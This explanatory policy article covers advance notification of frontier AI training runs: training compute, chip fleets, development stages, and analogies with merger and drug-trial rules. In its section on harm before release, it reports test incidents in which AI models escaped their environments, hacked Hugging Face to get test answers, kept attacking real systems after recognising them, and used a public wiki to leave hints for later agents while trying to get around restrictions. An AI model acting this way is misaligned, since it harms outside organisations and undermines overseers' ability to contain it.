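# Advance notification of large AI training runs and the control of AI chips

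## Training runs, computing power and AI chips

Advance notification is a legal duty on AI developers to tell a public authority about the training of a very large AI model before the training starts or passes a set size. The developer does not need the authority's permission to proceed. A training run is the computation that produces the model. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a large amount of data, usually for weeks or months.

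The proposal relies on the fact that training at the largest scale takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which few firms in the world can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these chips with data, algorithms and finished models, which are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so an outsider can detect them, count them and keep them from a buyer.

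### Compute, FLOP, chips and clusters

People in the field shorten "computing power" to "compute". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed.

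The number of operations in a large training run is so great that laws and researchers write it as a power of ten, and the most important figures here are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that the industry uses as a standard for comparison, can perform at most about 2×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, and most public figures on the scale of training come from it.

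An AI chip is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously. A computing cluster consists of many of these chips joined by fast networking to work on one training run. Most clusters sit in a single data centre, because sending data between distant chips wastes time. Companies own different kinds of chips, so researchers convert their totals into "H100-equivalents". One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

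### Why more compute has given more capable models

Training has two phases. The first, pre-training, is general. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. More parameters let the model capture finer patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn, but increasing either requires more computation. The second phase, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour and skills.

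Researchers call a model's average error its loss. On text outside the model's training data, the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided that the amount of data and the number of parameters grow too. These curves are known as scaling laws. A developer can fit one to the results of small runs and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it.

Skills improve less evenly than loss, though, and a low loss is not the same as a useful skill. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple sums, but scores jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that an all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, since a sum is either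 right or wrong. On either view, training compute predicts a model's general level better than it predicts any particular ability.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all, and attributes most of AI's progress to scale.

Better algorithms and post-training also make AI models more capable. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, a later phase of development, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch's index of model capability fits that finding. It has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released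 the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year.

A few observers go further. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, calls that OpenAI model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", arguing that nobody cared about its release and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon stopped talking about the imminent arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI staff remember customers liking the model more than expected, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr's summary of a discussion among them. One product is weak evidence either way, and the leading developers have kept multiplying their compute budgets.

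### From plan to release

Work on a large model starts long before its training. The GPT-4.5 project took about two years, and OpenAI's staff began it knowing that a big new cluster was on the way. Construction accounts for part of the lead time, since a data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. At this stage the developer's leaders and researchers know what model they hope to train, while builders and chip suppliers know only that someone wants a lot of capacity.

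Securing the chips is a major expense. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capital cost of about $35 billion. Anthropic did not have to raise that sum itself because it rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies. OpenAI does the same, reportedly mostly on long-term contracts. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips and allocate some of them to their AI laboratories.

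Even so, the rents are large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to use one data centre in Memphis and part of another, and that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. Some plans run to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the developers' current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

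By this stage, the cloud company knows which chips it has leased and for how long, and investors know roughly how much money is involved. Anyone with satellite images and building permits can follow the construction, which is how Epoch AI tracks data centres. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so outsiders estimate this from electricity and spending. A lease also doesn't commit a developer to a particular training run. In 2025, for example, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half for serving its users.

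Before the final run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and carry out trial runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The share spent on final runs was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The shares of computing operations may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, by the time a developer starts a final run, it has probably spent far more on this earlier work than the run will cost. Hardly anyone outside the company sees this work. Denain and Wu could study the Chinese firms only because both had published accounts to list their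 shares in Hong Kong.

Pre-training ties up a cluster's chips for weeks or months. No single cluster was big enough for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted by Lockwood, said the company had to spread the run over several, which forced it to change how its training software worked. Engineers inside the company can follow a run by watching the loss fall, but the public usually learns nothing about it. A cloud host can see that its chips are busy and drawing power, but not whether they are training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

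After pre-training comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of particular tasks, teach it to use software tools, and apply reinforcement learning, which makes good answers more likely by rewarding them. Post-training used to take a small fraction of the compute of pre-training. Its share is harder to judge now, partly because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. The model must generate long answers before there is anything to reward, so each dollar spent buys fewer operations.

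When the model is finished, the developer tests what it can do, including whether it could help someone cause harm. Staff can also start using it in their own work, sometimes heavily. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of the coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) that OpenAI's researchers use was doubling about every month in the autumn of 2026. A company may therefore be using a capable model before anyone outside knows it exists, and some models are never released. By the time staff can use a model, the developer has paid nearly the whole cost of making it.

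Once a model is released, its developer must also pay for the chips that run it for users. The public learns the model's name, price and abilities, but often not how much compute was used to train it. Epoch AI listed 33 published models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025, but it rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

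### The scale of a frontier run in 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI found that the run took the equivalent of 246 million hours on one H100, cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would have needed a little over three months. Much of this is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the estimates could be considerably off.

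Newer models have probably passed that mark, but their developers publish too little for anyone to be sure. According to the series in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the estimated price of the most expensive run as of July 2026 was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. These prices cover only hardware and energy. In an earlier study that also counted research staff, Epoch AI found that salaries made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model and energy just 2–6%. Epoch AI forecast in the same study that runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

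Runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this to stop at around nine months, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would get a stronger model by starting later with better tools. The central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that limit in May 2027, which would put a typical one at about seven months now. However, they could have reached it as early as August 2025 or could take until September 2029.

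Only a handful of companies can work at this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five American developers that probably had the most compute at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
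| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The count is not exact, because Epoch has not yet covered the leading Chinese developers in this series and knows little about what Microsoft and Amazon train for themselves. The five firms together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so others hold chips they could in principle use for a large run. The fleets are also growing quickly. SpaceXAI's largest data centre alone had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. A run that strains every firm one year therefore soon becomes routine for the largest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about six days if its whole fleet could have worked on one job without losing efficiency.

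Such a run takes deliberate planning. A university or start-up with 1,000 H100s would need 28 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. A company with enough chips has to divert them from paying customers or its own researchers, and its engineers must first prepare the data and get tens of thousands of processors working together. Senior people have to approve the expense, usually months ahead, and by then they have a fair idea of how much compute they will use.

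The European Union requires developers to notify it of the largest models. In 2023, the United States introduced a requirement to report on large training runs, but withdrew it in 2025.

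## What advance notification is and how it differs from registration, licensing and release review

A law on advance notification has to specify who must notify, what event triggers the duty, how early the notice must arrive, what it must contain, and what the authority may do on receiving it. Changing any one of these can produce a different kind of regulation, even if the law still uses the word "notify".

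### The five parts of the duty

The duty to notify usually falls on the company that trains the model. Lawmakers limit it to frontier developers (companies training at or near the largest scale) by setting a threshold for training compute, and some add one for revenue or spending. A law could also put a duty on the cloud company that rents out the chips.

The trigger for advance notification has to be something the developer knows before training ends. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, as a first filter. The authority would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models would then help decide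 which safety measures the developer must take.

The notice may be due a set number of days before training, on the day it starts, or when the run crosses the threshold. It may contain only the developer's name, the expected compute, the start date and the location of the computing cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that governments could later also ask for evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. The developer would in effect be arguing that the run is acceptably safe, as the operator of a nuclear power plant must argue of the plant.

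The authority that receives the notice may only be entitled to read it, or it may be able to ask questions, delay the run or refuse permission for it. It also needs a way to respond to undeclared runs, which a developer should have reported but did not. Belfield proposes halting these runs and possibly penalising the developer and the data centre.

### From notice to prohibition

The authority's powers place a law on a range that runs from notice alone to an outright ban.

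| Instrument | When the developer may start training | If the authority does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | As soon as it has sent the notice | Training goes ahead |
| Notice with a waiting period | After a fixed number of days | Training starts when the period ends |
| Notice with power to object | After a fixed number of days, unless the authority objects | Training starts when the period ends |
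| Permission required (licensing) | Only after the authority approves | Training cannot start |
| Prohibition | Never | Training remains illegal |

The biggest step is from letting an authority object to a training run to requiring its permission, because the run can then no longer go ahead if the authority doesn't respond. An understaffed authority that can only object will let runs through by default, whereas one that must give permission will delay them. Deadlines make the distinction less clear, since a licence that takes effect automatically after 30 days unless the authority refuses it works like a notice with a power to object.

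Belfield expects governments to move along this range as AI becomes more capable, first requiring notice, then a risk assessment, and eventually approval of particular runs. Regulators already require such approval for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. At the far end of the range is a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 that they would introduce a bill to impose, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their summary defines the banned systems by what they can do, including matching or exceeding human cognitive performance. A developer might not know before training whether the result would be illegal, so enforcing the ban at that stage would probably require a trigger that can be assessed in advance,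 such as compute.

Registration and release review fall outside this range because they don't concern a training run. Registration identifies a company, and release review is a government examination of a finished model before the developer makes it available to others. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* similarly distinguishes between hardware, the creation of a model and its dissemination. It also separates tracking an activity from licensing it, and in those terms advance notification is a way of tracking the creation of models.

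Release review can also be strict or mild. A 2025 bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would bar developers from deploying a covered model unless they complied with a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a milder proposal, in which testing before release is mandatory but the evaluator cannot block the model. If the evaluator misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up.

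### Merger notification in the United States

Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, American companies have had to notify the government before completing large mergers. Previously, they could complete a deal before the government had studied it. Even if officials later proved in court that the merger was illegal, judges were often unwilling to break up the combined company, according to the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act with the Department of Justice.

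The duty currently applies to deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*. Some deals are exempt, and the smaller deals above the threshold are covered only if the companies meet a size test. In most cases both buyer and seller must file. They must then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash offer directly to shareholders. The agencies can end the wait early. If they don't respond, the companies may complete the deal when the period ends.

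An agency that wants to know more can send a "second request" for documents and data before the period ends. The companies must then substantially comply and usually wait another 30 days. Only a court can extend the wait further without the companies' agreement. The agency cannot veto a merger itself, and according to the FTC's guide to merger review, the companies may go ahead unless a court order stops them. The agency's silence is not approval, because under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* of the U.S. Code, the government can still challenge a deal it let through. The same law keeps filings confidential, except for use in legal proceedings and disclosure to Congress.

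Most notices lead to no further action by the agencies. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025, and the agencies issued second requests in 41, about 2.1% of the transactions where they could have issued one. They took enforcement action against 18 deals that year, 16 of them reported under the Act.

Companies can also try to stay under the threshold. According to Jones Day's *FTC Secures $12 Million in Penalties for Alleged HSR Violation* (2026), the government accused Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart devices, of keeping its purchase of JC Medical below the threshold, then $119.5 million, by combining a cash payment with a simultaneous investment in the seller. The two companies agreed to pay $12 million, which the FTC calls the largest penalty ever for failing to file.

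The agencies have been less successful in asking for longer notices. In February 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down an expanded form that the FTC estimated would cost three times as much to complete as the old one. Mondaq's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* reports that the court found the agency had exceeded its authority and not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the extra costs. The government's appeal is on hold until the end of December, according to the National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*.

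### Applications to test new drugs

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" or lets the trial begin sooner. Investigators may not give the drug to human subjects until the application is in effect, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

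Companies call the IND an application, but they don't need an answer from the FDA to begin a trial. WCG's *Can a Protocol Get IRB Approval During the 30-Day IND Waiting Period?* describes the usual practice as "no news is good news". The FDA has more power than the merger agencies because it can stop a trial, even one already under way, without first persuading a court. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA defended its hold procedures partly by arguing that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue.

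Studies that enrol patients without their informed consent, under a special exception, cannot start just because the FDA has not objected. They need its written authorisation first, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)*. Selling a drug also requires approval, but the drug is exempt from that requirement for the trial while an investigational application is in effect, according to the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. The same product may therefore fall under a notice system, in which the regulator can object, when the company tests it and a licensing system when the company sells it. An AI law could likewise combine notice of training with a stricter rule for release, or require permission only for the runs that worry officials most.

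### What carries over to AI training

The case for acting early on mergers applies fairly well to training runs, because a finished model, like a completed merger, is hard to undo. A waiting period matters less for training runs, though. Two companies can complete a deal in a day, but a large training run lasts long enough that an authority with the power to halt it could do so after it starts. Waiting may also cost the developer little if it can file while its engineers are still preparing the data and the cluster. But a 30-day wait would be expensive if the chips were ready and had no other work. At the rate implied by the estimated cost of the Grok 4 run, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for that long would waste roughly $140 million.

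Planned compute can trigger notification of a training run, as price does for mergers. A developer could evade the requirement by splitting one run into several, each below the threshold, much as Edwards allegedly divided its payment. Compute is also less certain in advance than price, because a contract fixes the price of a deal but engineers can extend a run that is going well.

Belfield expects each of the few frontier developers to carry out only one or two large training runs a year, so an authority could read every notice closely, which the merger agencies cannot do with 2,000 deals. The confidentiality rule for mergers would be easy to apply to AI, and developers would surely insist on it.

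Two differences are more serious. The first is that the merger agencies and the FDA examine something that already exists. Merging companies have customers, prices and internal documents, and a drug company can test its compound in the laboratory and on animals before it applies. Before training, there is no model to examine, only a forecast of what it will be able to do, and such forecasts are unreliable for specific dangerous skills. If regulators sent a merger-style second request for more information at that stage, they would mostly receive plans.

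Merger officials also have a legal standard to apply, since the law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a comparable rule for deciding when a training run is too dangerous to start. Notice alone can work without such a rule, but a power to object can't, or at least not fairly, because officials would have no stated grounds for objecting and developers wouldn't know what would satisfy them.

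### Hard cases

Several current and proposed rules look like advance notification but apply at another stage. Under advance notification, the government learns something about a particular training run before the developer has used the computation for the run itself, though the developer may already have done preliminary experiments.

New York requires large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require annual registration, with the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts. It would forbid large developers to develop a frontier model without a current registration, but this differs from licensing because the registration clause gives officials no power to refuse one. Officials would know whom to contact but not when a run was about to start, so registration does not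 count as advance notification unless the company must also report each run beforehand.

The FRONTIER Act does not require advance notification of training runs, although it covers developers as soon as they begin one. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, but the report on each new model is due only before or at deployment. A developer could begin a run in January, finish it in June and publish its first document about the model in September.

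A US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. This is release review, because training is over by then. It is useful because officials can test the model instead of reading forecasts. The order also lets developers ask whether a model "under development" falls within the scheme. A developer that asked before or during training would be giving advance notice, but it is not required to ask.

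**Incident reporting.** New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents includes theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of it. If such an incident happened during training and the developer reported it promptly, officials would learn of the run while it was still under way. They would not learn from these reports about a run that had no incident, however large it was.

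A notice sent halfway through a training run is partly advance notice, because half the computation remains. The value of a late notice depends on the size of the run. If a developer must notify on crossing a threshold *T*, and the whole run will use *C* operations, the share of computation remaining then is 1 − *T*/*C*. For a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5×10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 leaves 80% remaining. On 100,000 H100s, the developer would cross it about 20 days into a run of more than three months. A run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP on the same chips would have only 9% left, or about two days of work. If the developer had a week to send the notice, it could arrive after training had finished. Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this problem by also requiring notice once a developer knows that it will meet the threshold.

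If a law requires a report only when a model is released, a company can train a model and use it for its own research without reporting it. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so its report on new models would not cover one used only internally. The bill partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries would come after the company had a model to use. A duty to notify based on planned compute would apply before training, whatever the company meant to do with the model.

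## The argument for telling governments before training starts

The idea took shape in the summer of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT had surprised officials in Washington, who knew only what companies chose to disclose about the models behind such products. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments keep confidential registers of the largest models, starting at or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so a company buying an AI service would have reason to ask for proof of registration.

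In the same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued more generally that regulators who cannot see what developers are doing may regulate the wrong things or cause unintended harm. It suggested informing regulators through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting or audits.

The registry fell slightly short of advance notification. It was meant to show officials who was training the largest models, but a developer can't describe a model's known capabilities until the model exists, and the ban applied only to deployment and use. *AI Model Registries*, a longer 2024 version by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, set the deadline for registration before public deployment. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required notice at an earlier stage. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to tell the government about "ongoing or planned" development of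 models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Later research on computing power gave a fuller justification for notifying governments before training. Sastry and colleagues listed reports from developers and cloud companies on training compute among the ways a government could track AI development, though they disagreed about which of the paper's measures they would want. Later in 2024, Belfield proposed a longer programme of regulation that began with notice before training. Hadfield, Heim, Belfield and several people at OpenAI had all worked on the Sastry paper, so the agreement among these works is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

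Outside that circle, reactions to the 2023 order varied. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thought the reporting requirement was proportionate because companies were spending billions on training while their chief executives warned that AI could be superintelligent within a couple of years. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, said that "giant experiments" were running with practically no outside oversight. He called reporting an important step but said much more was needed. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objected that a model could be dangerous without crossing the threshold.

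### The five premises

Put together, the case has five premises:

1. A model can do serious harm before its release, through use inside the company, theft, or loss of control during testing.
2. Governments need lead time to prepare tests, security and defences.
3. Developers know the planned scale of a training run early and can report it cheaply.
4. Few firms would have to report.
5. A government that knows about a run in advance can do something useful.

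The conclusion is that governments should require developers to notify them before the largest training runs start.

Four of these premises are essential to the argument. If models could do no harm before release, a government could wait and examine the finished product. If officials needed no time to prepare, they could ask for a notice when training ended. If they could do nothing useful with a notice, nobody should have to send one. And if developers didn't know the scale of a run in advance, they would have nothing to report.

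The low cost of reporting and the small number of firms strengthen the case but are not essential to it. A government could justify requiring a fairly expensive notice, or notices from 50 firms instead of five, if the rest of the argument held.

### Harm before release

Belfield argued in 2024 that governments should not wait until a model was trained, or even deployed, to learn what it could do, because by then it might already have caused harm or been stolen. There was little direct evidence for this at the time. In July 2026, two leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

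OpenAI (2026) reported that it was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype that it never intended to release. It had weakened the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

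Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI identified its models as the source. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

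OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, so these models, unlike OpenAI's, had not broken out of anything. They mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued after recognising that the target was real. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real.

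The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic did not find it until late July. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had noticed nothing.

Another case came to light in September. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to get around their restrictions.

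Governments learned of these events late, and largely from the companies. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both developers told the European Commission about the July incidents before making them public. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's main technology adviser, had been briefed, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The Commission also confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but its spokesman would not say when.

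In September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations, some of them governmental, about harmful or unexpected activity by its models during training and testing. Some public bodies found out about this activity because the models had affected their websites. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that newspapers had named the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected.

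Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said OpenAI should share "far more details" of the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In October, the Commission's AI Office demanded detailed information from both companies (Stegmüller, *Hugging-Face-Hack*).

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear how far this requirement covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the law covered the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents.

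The July incidents show that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to the internal prototype, so it would be hard to blame the public release of the other model. But the known damage is stolen credentials, exposed data and clean-up work, which is much less severe than the catastrophes that most worry supporters of advance notification. To argue from these incidents to catastrophes, supporters have to assume that more capable models will fail in similar ways with worse results. That seems reasonable, but the incidents alone don't prove it.

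There is less evidence for the other two routes to harm, theft and internal use. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024, no AI company met the third level, at which a developer can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. This shows that the companies were vulnerable, but it doesn't show that anyone had stolen a leading model. Developers' staff clearly rely on new models before the public can use them, but the best-documented incidents happened in tests rather than in everyday work.

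Advance notice also probably would not have prevented the July incidents. Officials would have learned nothing about faulty test environments from a minimal notice. A fuller notice that included testing plans, as Belfield suggests, might have led them to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests. After the attack, a list of companies training very large models might at least have helped investigators decide whom to call. But a developer can also make a prototype by training an older model further, and a notification requirement limited to large new runs might not cover this.

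### Time to prepare

Officials who want to test a model for dangerous abilities need time to arrange suitable tests, secure computers and trained staff. If they expect the model to be good at hacking, they may also want hospitals, banks and power companies to fix vulnerable software before the model is released. Epoch AI's central estimate is that a frontier training run now lasts about seven months. If a developer gave notice on the first day and spent a month testing the finished model, the government would have about eight months to prepare before release, compared with at most 30 days of early access under the American voluntary scheme.

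European officials have already had trouble preparing for a new model in time. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes their attempts to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Earlier notice would have let the two sides arrange meetings sooner, but the Commission's main difficulty was that it could not yet compel Anthropic to cooperate.

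Recruitment is a better example of work that must start before a model is finished. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission wanted 38 more people for the AI Office's enforcement work, and that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. An agency that discovers a shortage of specialists a month before a release will not fill it in time.

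Reviewing models before release might still give governments enough time. A government with the power to hold back a model could do so until testing was finished, and its evaluators would be examining a real system instead of a plan. For models intended for the public, this is a strong objection to requiring notification before training. With a long review, officials would also not have to prepare for models that turn out to be disappointing or that the developer abandons.

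A review triggered by release would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Even when a model is commercial, the developer keeps a working copy during the review, which its staff can use or a thief can steal. Delay is also more expensive once the company has paid for the training and wants to start earning the money back, so officials who need six more months will face heavy pressure to finish in one month.

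A notice at the end of training, before staff could use or test the model, would address some of these points. Officials could examine the model, and the rule could cover internal prototypes, but officials would have weeks instead of months to prepare. The case for telling them before training therefore depends on slow tasks, such as hiring, building secure facilities and helping the developer protect its systems. A government that had already done these things and kept a permanent team ready would gain less from earlier notice.

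### What developers can know in advance

A developer must plan the size of a large run so that it can reserve the chips and money. Heim and Koessler say that training compute is simple and cheap to calculate, and that a cloud company can check the figure without learning the developer's technical secrets. Belfield says that developers already assess risks when they plan a run, so sharing those assessments would add little work. That claim is more plausible for a brief notice than for a full risk assessment, which officials could send back with questions.

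Critics can accept all of this and still question how useful a compute estimate is for predicting what a model will be able to do. A developer may know that a run will use 3×10^26 FLOP without knowing whether the model will be able to help someone design a weapon. Later training makes prediction harder. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with 5×10^26 to 2×10^27 FLOP.

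Supporters of notification largely accept this. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. Anthropic explained after its incidents that developers test a model before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of". Hadfield and colleagues went further in 2023, arguing that some capabilities come from unpredictable interactions between models, people and organisations.

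Heim and Koessler, however, reached the opposite conclusion to the critics. If developers could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, a law could require them to report only those. Since they can't, officials need to know about all the largest runs and then find out which models deserve concern. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter.

This reply works well for notice alone, but less well for the risk assessments and approvals that Belfield expects to follow. A company that cannot forecast its model's abilities cannot give officials much evidence about them, so officials would have little basis for refusing approval. Belfield's suggestion of independent tests throughout training would help, since evaluators could examine unfinished versions as the model's abilities developed. They would need to know about the run, and early notice would let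 them schedule the tests.

Poor forecasts also reduce the value of lead time, because officials cannot build a specific defence against an ability nobody expects. They can still hire evaluators, agree on secure ways to share information and learn whom to contact at the company. Broad trends also give some guidance. OpenAI's report on the July attack cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showing that models were getting better at long hacking operations. A government could have prepared for models that were better at hacking without predicting that one would attack Hugging Face.

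### How many companies would report

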